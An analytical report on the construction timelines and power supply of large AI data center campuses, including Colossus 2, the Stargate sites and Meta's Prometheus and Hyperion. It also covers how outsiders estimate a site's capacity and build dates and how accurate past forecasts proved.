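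xAI rented trailer-mounted gas turbines to power the computers before the grid was ready. Colossus 1 had about 240 MW of them in 2025, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Most came from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which already owned turbines and could source more from third parties at short notice. By September 2025, xAI accounted for about 1,140 MW, or 67%, of Solaris's 1,700 MW order book. Renting let xAI avoid the several-year wait for a large new turbine, but the rental fleet is too small for many other developers to do the same at the same time.

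xAI paired the turbines with Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers, to smooth swings in the cluster's power use. Colossus 1 has 150 MW of them, according to Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!*.

xAI also did several jobs at once. It started training while it was still filling the factory with racks, and at Colossus 2 it equipped a power plant and the data center at the same time. The pace caused some trouble. Buntz (2025), in *Musk’s xAI launches Grok 3*, mentions mismatched firmware and faulty cables that engineers had to track down during the first build.

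Some of the early equipment was temporary too. In September 2025, crews at Colossus 1 were removing air-cooled chillers and adding large cooling towers. Epoch AI cut its estimate for the site from 340 MW to 268 MW and restored it in November. By February 2026, all the original chillers were out of use.

### The grid connection took much longer

TVA's board must approve any new customer that needs more than 100 MW. According to TVA officials in a Memphis Flyer report, the 150 MW request for Colossus 1 went through more easily because xAI agreed to cut its use when the grid is short of power. That let TVA and the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, meet xAI's timetable.

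Even so, the substation for this supply was only "almost connected" on March 6, 2025, according to Epoch AI, four months after TVA's approval and more than ten months after work started at the factory. Another substation, meant to bring the supply to 300 MW, was due in the fall of 2025. It looked complete in an image from February 2026, almost 22 months after work started. xAI installed 100,000 GPUs in about four months but needed nearly two years to get full power from the grid.

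Colossus 2 is following the same pattern at a larger scale. Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power* reports that SpaceX's AI division asked TVA to supply the campus directly. On November 29, 2026, Musk wrote that a 500-kilovolt connection to TVA would bring almost 1 GW more. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that TVA has given no capacity, date or route for this connection, and that its last documented approval was for an unspecified amount above 100 MW. The extra power is too uncertain to include in a schedule until TVA publishes a date.

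The batteries may help SpaceX get the connection sooner. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Megapacks in a satellite image from July 2026, and Knuhtsen and colleagues put the total being installed by November at 5.9 GWh. According to Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026), the batteries could let the campus stop drawing grid power for four hours when TVA asks. Over four hours, 5.9 GWh would supply about 1.5 GW. The default ratio puts the campus's current facility power at about 1.7 GW, but average use is usually well below capacity, so four hours looks feasible.

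### The turbines in Southaven

Colossus 2 gets most of its power from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis, where turbines had met strong opposition. In mid-2025 xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, and Mississippi regulators let it run turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

The plant had seven turbines running in September 2025, 27 (about 495 MW) in February 2026 and 69 (more than 1,200 MW) in July. In the five months to July, xAI added about 700 MW, the capacity of a large conventional power plant.

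Residents have complained for months about noise and pollution. Hundreds attended a hearing in February to oppose an expansion, but Mississippi's permit board later voted unanimously to let xAI run 41 more turbines continuously. xAI's application lists emissions of over 6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

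On April 14, 2026, the NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act. They allege that xAI installed and ran 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without the required permits and pollution controls (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the alleged emissions include more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is more than 20 times the 250-ton threshold that Project Jupiter's developers tried to stay under. It is also far above the figure in xAI's permit application, which covers different turbines.

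The US Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed. On October 19 Judge Debra Brown ruled that the department could join the suit but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 30 she also denied xAI's request to dismiss it. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air quality plan. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

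If a turbine on a trailer needs the same permit as one on a foundation, and needs it before installation, a developer copying xAI would still have to wait for a permit even if it avoided the wait for a new turbine. At Project Jupiter, permitting had already taken more than a year by late 2026. A court could also order penalties or new pollution controls at Southaven, although xAI would still have had its cluster running in the meantime.

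### SpaceX's target for 2027

In August 2026, on SpaceX's first earnings call, Musk said the company planned to add 6 to 8 GW of data center capacity in 2027, and possibly well over 10 GW. By November SpaceX had raised its estimate to about 13 GW, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. It is unclear whether these figures refer to IT power or facility power.

SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the industry, thinks the target is achievable. Knuhtsen and colleagues found 3.6 GW already under construction at several sites, including SpaceX's rocket campus in Starbase, Texas. They also identified more than 9 GW of possible data center capacity and over 8 GW of power to run it. If a building takes four or five months, SpaceX could finish two rounds of construction in a year. Musk has already carried out one large plan. In February 2025, he said xAI's next data center would draw about 1.2 GW, Buntz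 reported, and Colossus 2 probably passed that level within 16 months.

Still, 10 GW in a year would be far beyond anything SpaceX has done. In its fastest recorded interval, Colossus 2 added 456 MW of IT power in 70 days. A full year at that rate would give about 2.4 GW of IT power, or 3.3 GW of facility power. To reach 10 GW, SpaceX would need three or four sites that each kept up that pace all year, and most of them would have no existing building to convert. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues themselves call 10 GW "a different story" from the Memphis sites, because SpaceX would have to search the whole country for land with easy permits and access to gas.

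Chip supply is another obstacle. Nvidia was shipping enough hardware for roughly 4 GW a quarter in late 2026, so 10 GW would take its entire output for two and a half quarters. Musk has said SpaceX will use only Nvidia's chips, and in June SpaceX had no long-term supply contract. However, Knuhtsen and colleagues report signs in the supply chain of an extra order for 5 to 10 GW.

At the $50 billion per gigawatt that SemiAnalysis assumes, even 6 GW would cost $300 billion. SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on its AI business in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it would have to spend about ten times as fast as it did that quarter. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect Nvidia to help with financing and customers to pay $30 to $50 million per megawatt per year, which they say would recover the cost in under a year. By their figures, it would take 12 to 20 months, before running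 costs. They also expect customers to be able to cancel with 90 days' notice, as Anthropic and Google can under their current deals, but lenders usually want a longer commitment.

SpaceX could plausibly add several gigawatts in 2027, but it probably won't have 10 GW in service by the end of that year. A building that takes five months to construct and three more to fill with working computers must be started by the end of April to be in service by December 31. SpaceX would therefore need to go from 3.6 GW under construction in early November 2026 to about 10 GW started within six months.

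## How fast the Stargate sites and other gigawatt campuses were built

Colossus 2 ran its first cluster less than eight months after land clearing began, helped by an existing warehouse. Developers starting on empty land have taken at least twice as long. The best-documented example is the campus in Abilene, Texas. It is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centers for OpenAI's models. Stargate has seven sites in the United States, but only Abilene is known to be in service.

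### Stargate Abilene

Crusoe builds the Abilene campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe launched the project in June 2024, and Oracle originally planned to lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, according to Construction Owners' *Crusoe begins second phase of Abilene data center, adding six buildings*. When the partners announced Stargate in January 2025, the first building already had a finished shell, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers and power plants. That building entered service eight months after the announcement but 16 months after land clearing.

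Oracle started delivering racks in June 2025, about three months before the interior work was due to finish. On September 23, OpenAI and Oracle showed reporters around a half-completed campus with halls full of "tens of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the first building was fully in service three days later. The rest of Epoch AI's timeline is below, with facility power calculated as 1.4 times IT power.

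| Date | Buildings in service | IT power | Facility power | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 0.14 GW | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 0.29 GW | Planned date in a Texas filing, consistent with images |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 0.58 GW | Estimate based on images and an Oracle post |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 0.87 GW | Oracle's earnings call |
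| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1.15 GW | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

Epoch AI's report of April 17, 2026 put Abilene at 0.6 GW of facility power, with four buildings in service, but the site probably didn't reach that level until about a month later. Oracle wrote on April 22 that 200 MW was operational, which matches two buildings, or about 0.3 GW of facility power. The third and fourth buildings had looked complete from above since March, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two, which suggests they were still starting up.

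The November date is the least certain. According to Epoch AI, Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI then expected Building 3 to enter service in April, seven months after that September, so it assumed Building 8 would also need seven more months. Its timeline now has Building 3 entering service in late May, and the same reasoning would put Building 8 around November 18. In September, Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. The seventh building takes the campus just past 1 GW of facility power, so Abilene probably reached that level in November 2026, about 29 months after land clearing.

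The site already had a 200 MW substation dating from 2022, which Epoch AI considers enough for the first two buildings, so they did not have to wait for a new grid connection. Crusoe arranged power for the other six while it was still building the first two. It ordered gas turbines in December 2024 and had finished the on-site plant by March 2026. A second substation, with a capacity of 1 GW, looked complete in July.

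Crusoe delivered the first two buildings "in under a year", according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe plans 900 MW campus in Abilene to support Microsoft workloads*. Crusoe must have started counting some time after land clearing began, because the first building still looked unfinished almost 13 months into the work, in late June 2025.

### The expansion that Microsoft took over

In September 2025, OpenAI and Oracle planned to add about 600 MW near the Abilene campus, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank unveil 5 new Stargate AI data center sites*. Crews began clearing the land on November 2. By March 2026, OpenAI had decided to put the capacity at other sites and Microsoft had taken over the project, according to W.Media's *Microsoft to add 900 MW to AI campus in Abilene, Texas* (2026).

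Crusoe is constructing two buildings and a power plant for Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* estimates that each building will have 336 MW of IT power, more than three times as much as each of the original eight. Regulatory filings give completion dates of September 17 and November 11, 2027, for the data halls.

The first building should therefore take about 22 months from land clearing. Microsoft will have waited about 18 months from the announcement of its deal, because it took over land that crews had already begun to prepare. OpenAI gave up a place in a project already under way, and most of its other Stargate sites will probably not be finished until late 2028.

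### The other six US Stargate sites

Epoch AI found no computing hardware running at the other six sites in April 2026, and its later updates show none. This table updates the April list. Oracle will own the hardware at the first four sites and SoftBank at the last two.

| Site | Land clearing | IT power now / planned | First building expected in service | Completion expected | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
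| Shackelford County, Texas | August 2025 | 0 / 1,400 MW | August 2027 | November 2028 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | October 2025 | 0 / 1,750 MW | First half of 2027 in Oracle's plan, probably later | End of 2028 | On-site fuel cells using gas |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | January 2026 | 0 / 902 MW | Third quarter of 2028, but uncertain | End of 2028 | Grid |
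| Saline Township, Michigan | December 2025 | 0 / 988 MW | Unknown | End of 2028 | Grid, with batteries |
| Milam County, Texas | September 2025 | 0 / 857 MW | About April 2027 | End of 2028 | Mostly new generation and storage funded by the developer |
| Lordstown, Ohio | October 2025 | 0 / 214 MW | March 2027 | March 2027 | Probably grid |

The zeros for Milam and Saline may be out of date, because the latest detailed satellite images of both sites are from March 2026.

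Four sites have the same completion date, but for three of them it is largely a safety margin. In each case Epoch AI had evidence pointing to about the end of 2027 and allowed another year:

- Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* starts from a stormwater permit that runs to December 31, 2027. The site had no finished roofs in June 2026.
- Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* starts from the typical time other campuses have taken to reach a gigawatt.
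- Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* starts from the utility DTE's commitment to supply full power in December 2027, which can be extended by a year.

The fourth site, Port Washington, has a published target. DigitalBridge (2025), an investor in the developer Vantage, announced that construction would finish in 2028.

Shackelford has the most detailed schedule. Texas filings give a construction completion date for each of its ten buildings, from February 2027 to May 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months to each date for installation and commissioning. On this schedule, the first building would enter service about 24 months after land clearing, eight months longer than at Abilene, and the campus would pass a gigawatt of facility power after about 31 months.

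One possible reason is that Shackelford has no existing substation and no public plan to connect to the grid. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists 2.58 GW of planned generation, nearly 30% more than Epoch AI's estimate of the campus's facility power. An off-grid site needs spare capacity, so the developer has more to build.

The start date at Shackelford also depends on what counts as the start. W.Media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas* (2025) reported Vantage's groundbreaking in mid-December 2025. Epoch AI dates land clearing to August 1, four and a half months earlier.

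Lordstown and Milam will probably be the next sites to start operating. SoftBank and Foxconn are converting a former General Motors plant at Lordstown to make data center equipment, and the roof of the data center there was mostly in place by the end of July. Lordstown's March 2027 date comes from OpenAI's September 2025 statement that the two SoftBank sites could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown*. That date is a company target, but the progress on the roof makes it plausible. At Milam, filings list the handover of the first building for October 2026. Adding the six months allowed for Shackelford gives a start date around April 2027.

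The third-quarter 2028 date for first operation at Port Washington looks late given construction progress, and it comes only from Baxtel, a commercial directory. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* describes two buildings as about half roofed in July 2026, less than seven months after work began. If crews finish the roofs by the end of 2026, Epoch AI's 150-day rule would put first operation around the end of May 2027. Either the directory is too pessimistic or the buildings will have to wait for something else, such as power.

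Saline avoids the turbine orders and gas permits that an on-site plant would need. According to the State of Michigan's *Whitmer on Stargate Announcement from OpenAI, Oracle, Related Digital* (2025), the campus won't require any additional power generation. But its schedule depends on the utility, DTE. If DTE uses its full extension, finishing the buildings early would not bring the full campus into service sooner.

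### Four campuses built by other companies

This table compares four other large campuses with Abilene and Colossus 2, using Epoch AI's milestones. The gigawatt dates for the Amazon, Meta and Microsoft sites are based on the assumption that facility power is 1.2 times IT power.

| Campus | Land clearing | First operational | 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | By June 2026 (13 to 16 months) |
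| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | November 2026 (29 months) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | February 2024 | June 2025 (16 months) | March 2026 (25 months) |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | July 2023 | April 2026 (33 months) | May 2028, projected (58 months) |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | April 2022 | September 2025 (41 months) | July 2027, projected (63 months) |
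| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | December 2024 | End of 2028, projected (48 months) | End of 2028, projected (48 months) |

Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene were built much faster than the other three sites. Only Colossus 2 began with an existing building, so that can't be the only explanation. Power supply, building size and how companies divided the work into phases account for most of the other differences.

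#### Many small buildings at New Carlisle

Amazon built New Carlisle as a series of similar buildings with about 57 MW of IT power each. It cools them directly with outside air, so crews didn't have to install large chillers. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the first seven buildings (398 MW) were operational by June 23, 2025. Four more followed in December, five in March 2026 and two in October, for a total of 1,037 MW.

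Amazon gives a much shorter build time for its Indiana campus than Epoch AI does. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running seven months later. Epoch AI counts from land clearing, seven months before Amazon's start date, and puts first operation about two months after Amazon's date. Epoch AI inferred its operation date from the age of the roofs, so Amazon's may be the correct one. The head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed in October 2025 that about 500,000 chips were running there.

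After their first buildings opened, New Carlisle and Abilene grew at almost the same rate, about 57 and 55 MW of IT power a month. But New Carlisle took several months less to get from land clearing to a gigawatt, mainly because its first phase was almost four times as large as Abilene's. Amazon cleared the southern part of the New Carlisle site only four months after the northern part, so crews could work on later buildings before the first ones opened.

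Amazon had started foundations for 14 more buildings by May 2026. Epoch AI expects them to enter service in March 2028, because the earlier buildings took 22 months from the same stage.

#### Large buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin

Microsoft's first building at Fairwater Wisconsin has 369 MW of IT power, more than six times as much as one of Amazon's buildings. Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant* lists it as a 450 MW facility, close to 369 MW multiplied by 1.2. Because so much capacity was in one building, Microsoft had nothing in service until nearly all of that building was ready.

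According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, the cooling equipment and generators looked complete in September 2025, but Microsoft said the building became operational on April 16, 2026. The last stage therefore took almost seven months. Data Center Map's *Microsoft Fairwater 1 Campus* gives June 2026 instead, which would make the total about 35 months.

The gigawatt milestone makes Fairwater look slower than it is. Epoch AI expects the second building to bring facility power to about 880 MW in February 2027, after 43 months. The last 120 MW would have to come from another phase. Microsoft had already graded land for that phase when it switched to a new design with nine buildings, and crews were regrading the site in May 2026. Epoch AI expects all nine in May 2028, when facility power would reach about 2.7 GW.

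#### Finished buildings without power at Meta's sites

Prometheus combines conventional buildings, space in other companies' data centers and fabric-covered halls. The 2022 start date is partly misleading because Meta has had data centers in New Albany since 2017 and cleared the land for the first two Prometheus buildings more than three years before it announced the project. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that the first building started in September 2025 and that six buildings with 368 MW were running by January 2026.

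The fabric halls went up quickly but then had to wait for electricity. Five halls beside the southern gas plant looked structurally complete in May 2026 while crews were still working on the plant. On August 31, infrared drone video showed warm roof vents on four of the six halls there and about 69% of the plant's capacity operating.

In the northern part of the campus, crews began clearing land in June 2025 and had finished 12 halls by the end of August 2026, but none had power. Epoch AI expected the first six to start by November 30, when their gas plant was due to be fully operational. Its newest ranking lists Prometheus at 676 MW, so Epoch AI now counts those six halls as running. They took about 18 months from the start of land clearing, slightly longer than the first conventional building at Abilene. The other six may have to wait until July 2028 for a third gas plant.

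The gap could be longer at Hyperion. Three buildings were structurally complete by September 2026, 21 months after land clearing, with most of their cooling installed. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* still lists no operating capacity. It links the first nine buildings to two gas plants that the utility Entergy expects to finish by the end of 2028, and the rest of the capacity to another plant in 2029.

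A finished building at Hyperion could therefore stand without enough power for more than two years. Meta can limit the cost by buying the chips later, and it may find temporary electricity for one or two buildings before the power plants are ready. So the 48 months in the table is more a cautious estimate than a forecast for the first rack. Meta's target was 2 GW by 2030, according to Economy Middle East's *Meta unveils multi-billion-dollar plans for Prometheus AI data center*. That fits Epoch AI's projection of 2,064 MW of IT power at the end of 2029.

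### Huawei's Horinger site in China

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang warned that China could build data centers much faster than the United States, according to TechRadar's *'They can build a hospital in a weekend'*. Huawei's AI campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a partial test of this claim and of whether fast construction helps when chips are scarce.

Construction there has not been especially fast. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates land clearing to October 2023 and first operation to June 2025. That is 20 months, compared with 16 at Abilene and New Carlisle. Individual buildings have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation. Huawei took about 18 months for a similar building on its Wuhu campus, so Horinger may not be typical even of Huawei.

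The Horinger campus had 170 MW of IT power in August 2026 but only 81,000 H100-equivalents. Its computing capacity was 7% of Colossus 2's, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 report. If Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power, as estimated, Horinger had about 18% as much power and about 40% as much computing per megawatt.

Even if Huawei could immediately expand Horinger to 946 MW with the same mix of chips, the campus would have about 450,000 H100-equivalents, only 40% of Colossus 2's total. Huawei would need five and a half times as many chips as it has installed there. A separate Epoch AI report on Huawei's chips concludes that higher memory production in China won't be enough to close the gap in chip volume.

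Horinger may have unused rack space. In its estimates, Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding data center zone. If that rate applies to Huawei's halls, filling the empty racks would add nearly a third to the site's computing capacity without any construction. Faster building would help Huawei only if it had more chips than its existing halls could hold.

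Better chips have also contributed a lot to growth at the largest sites worldwide. The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, more slowly than the seven-month doubling in computing capacity. At these rates, computing per megawatt roughly doubles in two years.

### The range and the median

Six large US campuses have both a land clearing date and an estimated date of first operation. They are the five campuses in the earlier table that are already running and Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts clearing there in April 2023 and first operation in October 2025, 30 months later.

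| Interval | Sample | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing to first operation | 6 campuses already running | 8 to 41 months | 23 months |
| Clearing to 1 GW | 3 campuses that have reached it | 13 to 29 months | 25 months |
| Clearing to 1 GW, with projections | The same 3, plus Fairwater Wisconsin, Prometheus and Hyperion | 13 to 63 months | 39 months |

The median time to first operation is 23 months, but three campuses took 16 months or less and three took 30 or more. Hyperion is still not operating almost 24 months after land clearing. If it takes longer than the Atlanta site, including it would raise the median to 30 months.

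Counting only campuses that have already reached a gigawatt favors fast projects, because slow ones are still under construction. Including the three projections raises the median by more than a year. For a developer planning a gigawatt campus on empty land, 25 months would therefore be a good result.

Epoch AI uses a median of 2 to 2.5 years for this interval when it projects the Milam site. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years to reach 1 GW of facility power. That range consisted largely of forecasts, because Epoch AI did not expect the first campus to reach 1 GW until January 2026. It is probably the source of GlobeSt's figure for construction to "operation".

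These are also among the largest projects of some of the world's richest companies. Epoch AI estimates that only three of the 96 AI data centers it covers, Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene, have passed a gigawatt of facility power. According to its ranking notes, Epoch AI adds a planned site only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being completed. The sample therefore excludes projects that fail while their developers are still looking for land, power or money.

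## How to judge whether an announced completion date will hold

Developers rarely say when a particular building starts running, so most published dates for large campuses are outsiders' estimates. Outsiders can also use the evidence behind those estimates to check a developer's announced date.

### What outsiders can see

The Sentinel-2 satellites photograph a site about every three days, although clouds spoil some images. These free, low-resolution pictures are good enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished. To count equipment, an analyst needs commercial images in which one pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. Epoch AI tells data centers from warehouses by looking for cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators and a substation.

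Permits help show what a developer plans. An air permit application lists how many backup generators the site will have and how powerful they are. Their combined capacity is often close to the site's planned peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly install less. Some state filings also give a completion date for each building. For example, according to Epoch AI, the developer Vantage gave a delivery date of late 2026 for the first building at Stargate's Shackelford County campus, but the Texas filing lists February 2027. If installation and commissioning take six more months, computing would start around August 2027, about eight months after Vantage's date.

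Cooling equipment shows roughly how much power a site can use, because nearly all the electricity that computers consume turns into heat:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates each unit's cooling capacity from its type, size and number of fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, it estimated that seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each could provide 210.5 MW of cooling. Calculating the capacity from the water flow listed in a permit gives about 212 MW.

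An analyst who knows how many chips a site has can use a more reliable formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 accounts for IT equipment outside the AI servers. SpaceX's filing for its share offering describes the first cluster at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 GB200 chips with 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. Multiplying by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power. Six weeks before the cluster entered service, Epoch AI had counted enough chillers for about 200 MW, so the two estimates roughly agree.

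Company statements can confirm that the computers work, but a phrase like "fully operational" can describe a campus that is only partly built. DataCenterNews used it for Amazon's New Carlisle campus in October 2025, when seven of the 30 planned buildings were running, with about 0.5 GW of the planned 2.2 GW of facility power.

According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, SemiAnalysis also orders satellite images of particular sites on particular days, visits sites, asks regulators for documents that exist only on paper, and follows construction firms and local opponents on social media.

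### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI's estimates of a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 1,000 MW probably has between about 710 and 1,400 MW.

The cooling method is the less certain of the two. Cooling equipment's capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice the errors have been smaller, with estimates between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same comparisons, so it may be less accurate at new sites.

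Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for the first building, about four times its current estimate. It noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Using several independent sources helps. Epoch AI estimated the facility power of each building at Abilene from six sources, including the substations, chillers and gas turbines. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

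Musk's claim in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt was a good public test of the method. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling capacity. Epoch AI concluded that the site could not run its advertised 550,000 GPUs at full power, even in winter, and expected it to reach a gigawatt in May, according to 3DTested.

SpaceX's filing later supported the outsiders. Around the start of June, more than four months after Musk's claim, the company still reported only the first two clusters as finished, totaling about 0.7 GW of facility power.

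The method also has several blind spots:

- **Unknown sites.** Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Sites under 100 MW are the easiest to miss.
- **Hidden cooling.** Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work for them. Estimates for New Carlisle depend on permits, generators and Amazon's statements.
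- **Work indoors.** A satellite can't show whether technicians have installed the racks or fixed a faulty network. Infrared drone images can help by showing which buildings give off heat.
- **Changes of plan.** Permits describe what a developer intended when it applied. Microsoft paused the second phase at Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025, for example.
- **Users.** Images rarely show which company is using the computers, or how much of the site it has.

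The factor of 1.4 describes only errors in power. We can check how accurate the dates are by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

### Five forecasts from November 2025

On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five US campuses would reach 1 GW of facility power. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch's later estimates, using Epoch's default ratios to convert IT power to facility power. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta campus is in Fayetteville, Georgia.

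| Site | Forecast | Latest estimate below 1 GW | First estimate above 1 GW | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | February 9: 626 × 1.2 = 751 MW | March 23: 910 × 1.2 = 1,092 MW | About 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April 6: 490 × 1.4 = 686 MW | June 15: 946 × 1.4 = 1,324 MW | 2 to 4 months late |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | Late November: 636 × 1.2 = 763 MW | None projected | Not reached |
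| Prometheus | May 2026 | Late November: 676 × 1.2 = 811 MW | July 2027, projected: 868 × 1.2 = 1,042 MW | Not reached, probably 14 months late |
| Abilene | July 2026 | September 10: 618 × 1.4 = 865 MW | November 1: 824 × 1.4 = 1,154 MW | About 4 months late |

None of the five sites reached a gigawatt on time. Three were two to four months late, and two still haven't reached it.

The choice of ratio makes little difference. A ratio of 1.4 gives 890 MW for Fayetteville and 946 MW for Prometheus, both still below a gigawatt. Abilene would fall just short of a gigawatt at a ratio of 1.2, but several sources support about 1.4 for that site.

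The lengths of the delays are less certain. Epoch AI inferred the March date for New Carlisle and the dates for the last two buildings at Abilene from how long earlier buildings had taken. Any of these dates could be wrong by a month or more. Most of the later figures are also Epoch AI's own, so it is in effect judging its own accuracy.

The misses have different causes. At Abilene, Epoch AI's forecast was close to the announced schedule, which was mid-2026 for the last six buildings, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that the forecast for the last two buildings moved from July to November after an Oracle post in April 2026 implied that only two buildings were running.

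Part of the problem at Prometheus was deciding which buildings to count. In April, Epoch AI removed five conventional data centers and a fabric hall after an industry expert said they weren't part of the AI project. That cut the planned computing capacity from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. The site was still under half a gigawatt in May, so the correction explains only part of the shortfall. The fabric halls also got power long after they were built.

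Fayetteville fell short mainly in size. Epoch AI called the site "borderline 1 GW" in 2025 but now expects no growth beyond 636 MW of IT power. Epoch AI notes two more buildings under construction on the campus but doesn't know whether they are for Microsoft.

Epoch AI was better at forecasting the size of the largest site. It expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. In late November, it ranked the site first, with 1.475 million.

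The three sites that reached a gigawatt took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as Epoch AI expected, counting from the day of each forecast. Taking the middle of the forecast month as the expected date, the expected waits were 72 days at New Carlisle, 103 at Colossus 2 and 253 at Abilene. The actual waits were 139 days, 153 to 223 days, and 362 days, respectively. For a campus where buildings are already going up, it seems reasonable to add half to the remaining time and cautious to double it. This is a rough rule because it is based on only three sites, and it leaves out the two worst misses.

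### The dispute over how many projects are late

In February 2026 Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, estimated that 30 to 50% of the large data centers due that year would be late. It counted 140 projects worldwide, totaling at least 16 GW of planned capacity, according to Latitude Media (2026). Only 5 GW was under construction, and a quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power. In 2025, 26% of the 110 projects it expected were late. The main causes it gave were limited power, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026).

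Most of these were delays. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) notes that Sightline had only nine canceled projects in its database.

Currence, an energy intelligence firm, published very similar figures in July: 16 GW due in 2026, 5 GW under construction and 30 to 50% likely to be late (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). The two firms may be using some of the same data, so it would be risky to treat Currence's report as independent confirmation. It would also be surprising if the amount under construction had stayed at 5 GW from February to July.

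Currence's figures don't fit its delay rate very well either. It found no visible construction for 11 of the 16 GW and gives a typical build time of 12 to 18 months. A project that had not started by July could hardly open by December, so about 69% of the capacity should be late. Either the delay rate is too low or Currence missed a lot of construction.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that these counts miss a lot of construction. They were responding to news stories based on Sightline's US figures, which showed about 5 of the 12 GW due in 2026 under construction. They say satellite images show more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest hyperscalers' own sites alone.

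They also argue that much of the supposedly late capacity was never likely to open in 2026:

- Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026. Satellite images show no work there.
- APR Energy planned to open the first phase of a 400 MW Texas campus in early 2026. When it announced this in June 2025, it was still looking for a developer and customers.
- Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, with only 50 MW due in 2026. Some trackers listed all 1.2 GW for that year. The first phase does look late, since crews had not started the shell by June 2026.

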